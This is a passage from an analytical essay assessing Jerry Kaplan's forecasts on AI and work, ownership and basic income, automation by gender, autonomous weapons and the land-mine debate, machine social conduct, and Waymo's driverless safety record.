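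Kaplan is mainly interested in the signal that the loans would send. He told the Carnegie Council that lenders might turn down a law student and back a nurse, because hospitals need nurses. The example is sensible, but it assumes that lenders can tell which skills will be in demand years from now, while Kaplan's central complaint is that skills go out of date faster than anyone can plan for.

Kaplan credited the idea to the economist Milton Friedman, among others. In a 1955 essay on education, Friedman suggested that investors buy a share of a student's future earnings, much as they buy shares in a company. Later versions, known as income-share agreements, have a poor record. Yale tried one in the 1970s in which students repaid as a group. High earners bought their way out, others stopped paying, and the rest still owed the balance until Yale cancelled the remaining debts in 2001. Purdue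 University started a programme in 2016 and stopped offering new agreements in 2022. In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, an American regulator, banned the coding school BloomTech from consumer lending. It found that the school had told students its agreements weren't loans and had advertised job placement rates far above its own internal figures.

Kaplan's design avoids some of these problems because the borrower owes a fixed debt, which gives successful people less reason to stay away, and the loss falls on an employer that knows whether it plans to hire. But an employer that has guaranteed someone's loan will want that person to stay, and some American companies already bill workers for their training if they quit. The World Economic Forum article calls the idea useful but far too small. It argues instead for a system in which everyone earns portable claims over a lifetime,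 through work, study or community service, and exchanges them for retraining, family leave or extra retirement income.

### Spreading the ownership

Kaplan's other forecast is that the rich will hardly need workers, and in that case he wants more people to own shares. The government would certify how broadly each company is owned, using a measure he calls the public benefit index, and tax broadly owned companies less. Americans would also choose which companies to invest part of their Social Security money in. According to *The Economist*, this would spread the gains from companies that use AI to make a great deal of money while employing few people.

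The Social Security part matters most, since someone who has just lost a job is unlikely to be buying shares. A tax break for listed companies also comes late, because OpenAI and Anthropic grew enormous while they were still private and ordinary savers could not easily buy their stock. The index would need to account for how much each person holds, because a company with a million small shareholders and one founder who owns half of it isn't really spreading its wealth.

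Kaplan also supports a guaranteed basic income or a negative income tax, which pays money to people whose earnings fall below a certain level. He compares it to the Homestead Acts, under which the government gave land to people who would work it. He says this wouldn't require taking today's wealth from the rich, because in 40 years there will be twice as much to share. But he expects the job losses within about 20 years, and at his own growth rate the country would be only about 41 percent richer by then. He also said that "study after study" had shown that people given a basic income don't get lazy but become more entrepreneurial. Later evidence is less favorable. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt et al., 2024) found a small drop in work among low-income Americans who received $1,000 a month for three years. They worked a bit over an hour less each week than a comparison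 group.

### Would it be worse for men?

Kaplan made a more specific forecast in *The Age of the Robot Worker Will Be Worse for Men* (*The Atlantic*, August 2015). The article starts from an Oxford study of more than 700 occupations, which concluded that machines could take over 47 percent of American jobs within a few decades. Kaplan noticed that men held many of the jobs at risk. Men held 97 percent of construction and carpentry jobs, which had more than a 70 percent chance of automation, while women held 93 percent of nursing jobs, which had almost no chance.

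He reasoned that machines are good at tasks that an engineer can specify easily and check objectively. Anyone can see whether a robot has painted a house properly, but it's much harder to tell whether a patient with dementia would like a warmer blanket, or what a crying baby wants. Jobs with a wide range of duties are also safer, because a machine has to match all of them before it can replace the worker. He concluded that families might end up living on the wife's income, with husbands who no longer had a place in the workforce.

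Kaplan's argument is weakest on secretaries. More than 95 percent of America's nearly 3 million secretaries and administrative assistants were women, and Kaplan wrote that they faced "no such imminent threat". But the Oxford study he relied on gave most secretaries a 96 percent chance of automation, higher than its figure for truck drivers. Mic's *Robots Are Coming for Your Job* pointed out at the time that women did most corporate administrative work and that men who lost their jobs would probably compete for the ones women held. OnLabor's *The gender gap in a post automation world* agreed that jobs built on social contact were relatively safe, but rejected the conclusion that women would benefit more.

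Researchers have continued to disagree. Cortes and Pan (2019), in *Gender occupational segregation and automation*, expected the next wave of automation to be harder on men. According to the World Economic Forum's *Working women are more at risk of job automation than men* (2019), the Institute for Women's Policy Research found the opposite that same year. The institute gave administrative assistants, office clerks, bookkeepers and cashiers more than a 90 percent chance of automation. Generative AI has since strengthened the case against Kaplan, because it can write letters and summarise documents but can't do manual work such as hanging a door. Companies have even used chatbots to calm irate customers, which was one of his examples of a safe task, though he still looks right about nurses.

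### How the forecasts have done

In December 2016 Kaplan said that radiology "soon will be obsolete". Some specialists thought so too, and radiologists were debating it at their annual meeting that winter. RSNA's *Not So Elementary* (2016) describes a session where the speakers disagreed about whether computers could replace them within 20 years. RSNA's *Evolution of Machine Learning Will Strengthen Radiology* (2016) covers another talk at the meeting, in which Keith Dreyer of Massachusetts General Hospital predicted that AI would strengthen the profession.

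Dreyer was right. In *Will AI cause radiologists to go the way of horses?*, Ridley cited an article that put the number of American radiologists at 34,000 and suggested the country might soon need far fewer. The Neiman Health Policy Institute counted about 37,500 who were enrolled to treat Medicare patients in 2023. The two counts may not use the same method, but neither suggests that the profession is disappearing, and in 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of training places in diagnostic radiology.

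Kaplan could have avoided this mistake by applying what he had told Route Fifty earlier in 2016, that "we don't automate jobs -- we automate tasks". Radiologists read scans, but they also decide which scans to order, perform procedures and talk to other doctors. When software makes the reading faster, hospitals can order more scans.

His wider forecast is harder to summarize because his emphasis changes. In January 2016 he said that putting people out of work was almost the definition of automation. In July 2017 he published an essay in *The Wall Street Journal* called "Don't Fear the Robots". Its summary, quoted by Bay (2017) in *Whoooops…. I had the wrong article!! Let's try it again*, says that smart machines will replace some jobs but "create many more". CDDRL's *Don't fear the robots* quotes him as going further, saying that robots won't "even destroy jobs". These statements are consistent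 if he means the total number of jobs, which can rise even as many people lose their work. Art Bilger, who runs the retraining campaign WorkingNation, thought the essay overlooked those people, and replied in the *Journal* that "masses of masseuses" wouldn't ease the pain of millions of workers.

The "couple of decades" are now about half over, and studies published in 2026 reached different conclusions about what has happened. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the American jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, but found no clear fall in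 total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, November 2026). Youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, so something else may have caused at least part of the country's decline.

The mass displacement Kaplan described in 2016 hasn't arrived so far. His typical victim is someone like the weaver, who trained long ago for work that no longer exists. The American and French studies instead show signs of harm among people at the start of their careers, whose training is recent. Another course won't help them much if companies have stopped hiring beginners. For them, the more useful half of the job mortgage would be the employer's promise of a job.

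### The value of human craft

Kaplan still expects people to find new kinds of work. In her introduction to their October 2026 interview, Lehmann writes that he believes AI will make human craft more valuable. In 2015, while answering readers' questions on Product Hunt, a website for new technology products, he similarly predicted that arts and crafts would become jobs and that unpleasant work only people could do would pay well. In January 2016 he told the Carnegie Council that a richer society would pay people to grow prize orchids or play in symphony orchestras.

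There's a good economic reason to expect this. When machines make most things cheap, people have more money left for things machines can't supply, and a handmade table may be worth more because a person made it. But some of Kaplan's examples show how hard it is to guess which jobs will supply those things. He also suggested Bitcoin mining, which is now mostly done by warehouses full of computers.

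The claim about craft fits his 2015 warning only if enough people can afford what craftspeople make. If the gains go to a few owners, a small number of very good cabinetmakers might do extremely well by selling to them. A truck driver who loses his job at 50 can't become a concert violinist, and if thousands of former drivers take up carpentry instead, they will push down each other's prices.

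## Letting machines decide: weapons, cars and everyday conduct

A machine that takes over a person's job also takes over the decisions involved, such as when a driver should brake or a soldier should shoot. Kaplan thinks people should judge such machines by how they behave compared with the humans they replace, and he has applied this test to weapons, cars and ordinary manners. The test works best for cars, where there is now a lot of evidence.

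### The case for smarter weapons

On 28 July 2015 more than 1,000 AI researchers, roboticists and others, including Musk, Hawking and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, published an open letter calling for a "ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control" (quoted in Human Rights Watch, 2015). Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. The letter's example is an armed quadcopter that searches for and kills people who fit certain criteria (reprinted in EDGE3 Technologies, *EDGE3 Signs Open Letter from AI and Robotics Researchers*, 2015). The definition excludes cruise missiles, as well as drones whose human pilots choose every target.

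Kaplan replied about three weeks later in *The New York Times*. In *Robot Weapons* (2015), he first rejects the signers' comparison with chemical and biological weapons, which nobody can control after releasing them. He argues that an AI weapon could spare civilians, work only in a certain area or for a certain time, and stop when its operators tell it to or when it loses contact with them. But he also counts blinding lasers among the "dumb" weapons, though a soldier can aim a laser at one person's eyes. Countries banned those lasers because of what they do to the victim, so a precise weapon can still be unacceptable.

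His main example is the land mine, which explodes under whoever steps on it, often long after the war ends. Kaplan imagines adding an inexpensive camera, other sensors and software simpler than a smartphone's. The mine could then distinguish adults from children and animals, check for a uniform or a gun, or attack only military vehicles. The signers' ban would cover this mine, even though it would be less cruel than the ones armies already use.

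Kaplan also argues that machines feel no fear or hatred, so they won't panic under fire and shoot at everything in sight, as a soldier might. He counts it as an advantage that they won't "willfully ignore orders", though soldiers sometimes do so because they have been ordered to shoot civilians. He asks how many soldiers might die waiting for someone to approve a shot that a computer could take instantly.

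Kaplan then quotes the philosopher Bradley Strawser, who argues that leaders must protect people "engaged in a justified act" as far as possible without interfering with those people's ability to act justly. Kaplan concludes that if an AI weapon can do a dangerous job in a person's place, "we have a moral obligation to use it". This leaves out Strawser's two qualifications, which exclude an army fighting an unjust war and a machine that is worse than a soldier at recognising civilians.

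In a hostile post, *To promote his book about thriving in the age of robots*, a blogger complained that Strawser had recently co-written a paper that seemed to reach the opposite conclusion. The blogger probably meant a 2015 paper by Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Strawser, who argue that a machine can't act for the right reasons even if it makes the same choices as a good soldier. Kaplan's readers would have thought Strawser agreed with Kaplan about autonomous weapons, but he apparently didn't.

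Near the end, Kaplan adds the conditions that the weapon must be as effective as a human soldier and "fully controllable". These bring him closer to the signers than his tone suggests, since they wanted to ban weapons beyond human control. But he and the signers disagree about what control means. Kaplan objects to having a person approve each attack, because that is slow, and would accept being able to call the weapon off. If a weapon fires faster than anyone can react, though, it can shoot people before anyone calls it off.

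### Wallach's reply

Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at Yale, answered the essay. The *Times* printed part of his response as a letter headed "Banning Land Mines", and the full text appeared online as *Ensuring Human Control Over Military Robotics* (2015). He called the land-mine example "irresponsible". Most mines are buried, so soil would block the camera's view. A designer could avoid this by putting the sensor above ground, but Wallach also objected on political grounds. By his count, 161 countries had signed the Ottawa Treaty, which bans antipersonnel mines, and he feared that the promise of a computerised mine would make such weapons seem acceptable again.

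People had already proposed better engineering as an alternative to the treaty. A letter in The New York Times (1998) defended American mines that destroy or deactivate themselves within 4 hours or 15 days, and recommended a different policy instead of signing. A timer is a much simpler way to do part of what Kaplan wanted from the camera. Yet mines and unexploded ordnance killed or injured 6,929 people in 2025, the most in five years. About 84 percent were civilians, and half of those were children, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). The blog Afflictor argued against Kaplan that safer mines don't help much if the people who lay mines don't want them, because people often use mines for the terror they cause.

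Wallach accepted that robots could save lives in some battles, but he thought Kaplan had left out the long-term harms. He wrote that one robotic device that accidentally started a war would wipe out all the benefits. That depends on the war, and people can start wars by mistake too. He was more convincing about a leader who chooses to start a war because none of his own troops will die in it. Kaplan compares a soldier with a machine in the same battle, but if machines halve the deaths in each war and make wars three times as common, more people die. This problem gets worse as weapons improve, so testing won't solve it.

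Wallach also warned of an arms race in which fast machines mow down human soldiers, and of a "dilution of human responsibility". If a mine mistakes a farmer's hoe for a rifle, the commander, the programmer and the manufacturer can all blame each other. Kaplan does not discuss this in his essay. According to Wallach, even Ronald Arkin, a roboticist who thinks such weapons might follow the laws of war better than soldiers, wanted to use them only in tightly limited settings with effective human oversight.

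Wallach went too far when he said that letting machines make life-and-death decisions already violates international humanitarian law. If that were clear, diplomats would probably not have spent 13 years discussing whether to write new rules. But he was frank about the weak points in his case, conceding that autonomous weapons, unlike land mines, have clear benefits and that no inspection system would be foolproof.

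### Would a ban work?

Kaplan's last argument against a ban is that AI weapons "aren't rocket science", so adversaries with different ethical standards may get them anyway. He proposes instead that countries agree on weapons standards, require proper testing and control the weapons after deployment. But a government that ignores a ban can ignore standards just as easily, and Afflictor doubted that Kaplan's standards would ever be universal.

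Kaplan's position is partly defensible, because complying with a standard is less of a sacrifice than complying with a ban. A country that obeys a ban gives up the weapon and may have to fight someone who kept it, whereas a country that follows a standard still has the weapon. But standards would mostly restrain the armies that least need restraining, and would do little about the dictators and terrorists Kaplan had warned his audience at Google about.

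Bans have also worked better than he implies. An article on the Indian news site The Wire argues that the bans on biological weapons and blinding lasers have succeeded, and that stigma has limited the use of chemical weapons and land mines even where countries broke the bans or never joined them. Amnesty International USA's *Joint statement on the Trump administration's new landmine policy* said that 41 of the more than 50 countries that once produced land mines had stopped.

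Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have since left the Ottawa Treaty, citing the security situation in their region. Russia never joined and has used mines widely in Ukraine. Ukraine has also laid mines and has announced that it is suspending the treaty, which the treaty doesn't allow. The five countries gave up the ban when a neighbour outside it became more threatening, which is the weakness Kaplan described. Still, according to ABC News, 162 countries remain in the treaty, including three new members. MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026) reports that 115,000 antipersonnel mines were destroyed in 2025.

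There is no treaty on autonomous weapons. A week of UN-backed talks in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed starting negotiations, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting them. The talks took place under a convention on conventional weapons that works by consensus, so any country can block an agreement (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Russia rejected the word "negotiate", according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028* (Mills, 2026) reports that the United States and Israel also opposed a binding treaty, while more than 100 countries wanted one.

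This weakens Kaplan's proposal as much as the signers'. Binding international standards would need the consent of the same governments, and 11 years after his essay, neither the ban nor the standards exist.

Meanwhile, armies have started using the technology. The countries that wanted a treaty pointed to AI-powered weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. Activists told ABC News that drones able to strike on their own have appeared in a few conflict zones but are not widely used. More often, software suggests a target and a person approves it. In 2024 the magazine +972 reported that Israeli intelligence officers it interviewed said they had sometimes spent about 20 seconds checking a target an AI system had picked in Gaza. The Israeli military said its analysts had to examine targets independently. If the officers' account is right, a rule requiring human approval may not achieve much,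 which is a problem for both Kaplan and supporters of a ban.

None of this shows whether machines kill fewer civilians than soldiers do. Armies have little reason to publish the figures, and they can understate civilian deaths by counting the victims as fighters.

### Behaving acceptably

Kaplan spoke more generally about how machines should act at the Carnegie Council in late 2016. He used the term "computational ethics" for the design of machines that do things we normally expect to require ethical judgment. He said the machines "don't have to be ethical" and only have to behave in ways society finds acceptable. He was impatient with philosophers who wanted to settle first which moral theory was correct. He considered getting machines to follow normal social conventions the greatest challenge for AI over the next 10 to 20 years.

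Kaplan draws his examples from everyday life. A self-driving car takes a parking space ahead of someone who is looking for one. A robot stands in a queue for its owner. Robots delivering Chinese food fill the pavement and push pedestrians into the street. Ticket touts use bots to buy up concert tickets the moment sales open, and fans get seats far from the stage or none at all. Kaplan said people would be furious, and would be passing laws, if they could see the robots cutting in line.

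In most of these cases, a rule that is fair among people can stop being fair when machines follow it, a point Kaplan only hinted at. Queues are fair partly because everyone has to spend time waiting. Machines can wait with almost no sacrifice, so "first come, first served" favours whoever owns the most machines. Something similar is happening on Californian roads. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, gave about 51,000 driverless rides a day in the state in September. Nearly half the miles its cars now drive are without a passenger. Even when they obey every traffic law, empty cars can take up road space that other people need.

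Kaplan objects to machines whose friendliness tricks people into acting against their own interests. He imagined putting a cute robot in Times Square with a little cup, asking passers-by for a dollar. He thought it would collect money all day, though it is really "a vending machine". Another robot might plead with a customer to buy a watch because its owners will cut its power if it misses its sales target. Kaplan has no objection to a friendly machine that helps a traveller find a train at Penn Station.

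The begging robot and the ticket bot do what their owners want, so they don't fit Kaplan's usual view of dangerous behaviour as a design mistake. Teaching engineers about social conventions helps when a company has been careless, but not when it makes money by breaking them. The United States passed a law against ticket bots the same month the Carnegie Council published the talk, but regulators didn't bring their first cases under it until 2021.

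"Acceptable" is also an unclear standard. In the same talk, Kaplan said that surveillance in China would make his listeners' hair stand on end, then said that China has "a different culture; they don't mind that". If he is right about Chinese opinion, the surveillance passes his test. He evidently disapproves of it, so he must be relying on some further idea of what is right, which is what the philosophers were asking about.

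For everyday machines, though, Kaplan's shortcut is sensible. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser may be correct that a machine never acts for the right reasons, but a pedestrian mostly cares whether the delivery robot stops. For cases where it doesn't, Kaplan compared robots to dogs, whose owners are responsible for some of the harm they do but not all of it. If a robot on its way to Starbucks pushes someone off the pavement and kills them, its owner shouldn't face a murder charge but does bear some responsibility. He thought some robots might eventually need licences, and even a limited legal personhood like a company's, so that a robot lawyer could pass the bar and later lose its right to practise. Disbarment would be an odd punishment for a robot, which has no career to lose, but it would take a bad product off the market.

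### The duty to deploy driverless cars

Kaplan told the same audience that self-driving cars would kill some people but far fewer than human drivers do, and that there was "an ethical obligation to get that technology out there as quickly as possible". He also said the cars could already drive better than a human, "no question about it". That claim was premature in 2016, when no company ran a driverless taxi service for the public. Self-driving cars have now driven enough to test his prediction.

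By March 2026, Waymo had driven 220.6 million miles without a driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those of people driving in the same areas. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research group, did its own study of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 (IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*). TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives that study's rates.

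| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury (Waymo's data) | 0.71 | 3.91 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle (Waymo's data) | 0.30 | 1.68 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death (Waymo's data) | 0.01 | 0.23 | 94% |
| Serious enough to report to police (IIHS) | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% |

Waymo's cars were in about three crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, compared with about 50 expected at the human rate. They also had 93 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, so people who haven't chosen to ride in them benefit too. By September the cars had driven 271 million miles, and Waymo said they had avoided 841 injury crashes (Loupia, 2026, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*).

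These are Waymo's own calculations, but they use crash reports that American regulators require, and outside researchers can check them. Some of the comparison is rough. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32 percent of crashes that go unreported to police. The human figures leave out freeways and don't adjust for the time of day. They also include drunk and exhausted drivers, so a careful, sober driver would come closer to the machine. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that the insurers' study found a smaller advantage for Waymo overall, and that Waymo had a higher crash rate than human drivers in Austin. Waymo's more recent figures for Austin show 79 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but they use a different measure.

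Kaplan's claim was about deaths, for which the evidence is weaker. Americans have roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, so 271 million miles of average driving would produce about three, too few for a reliable comparison. But cars that cause so few serious injuries are unlikely to be just as deadly, so Kaplan was very probably right.

The data support deploying Waymo's cars more than they support deploying self-driving cars in general. In 2018 an Uber test car with a safety driver on board killed a pedestrian in Arizona. In 2023 a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors company, dragged a woman along a San Francisco street after another car had hit her, and California suspended its permits. Both programmes eventually closed. Waymo started as a Google project in 2009 and didn't open a fully driverless service to the public until 2020. Now that Waymo's record is this good, delay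 probably leads to avoidable deaths, and the obligation Kaplan asserts is a serious argument against cities that keep its cars out. But in 2016 nobody could have known which company's cars would turn out to be safe.

Kaplan used the same reasoning in his weapons essay, noting that AI researchers wanted self-driving cars soon because electronics that react quickly and monitor the road constantly would save lives. The comparison fails because other drivers want the car to recognise them, while an enemy will hide his rifle, take off his uniform or throw a blanket over the camera. A weapon that passed every peacetime test could therefore start making mistakes as soon as someone had a reason to fool it.
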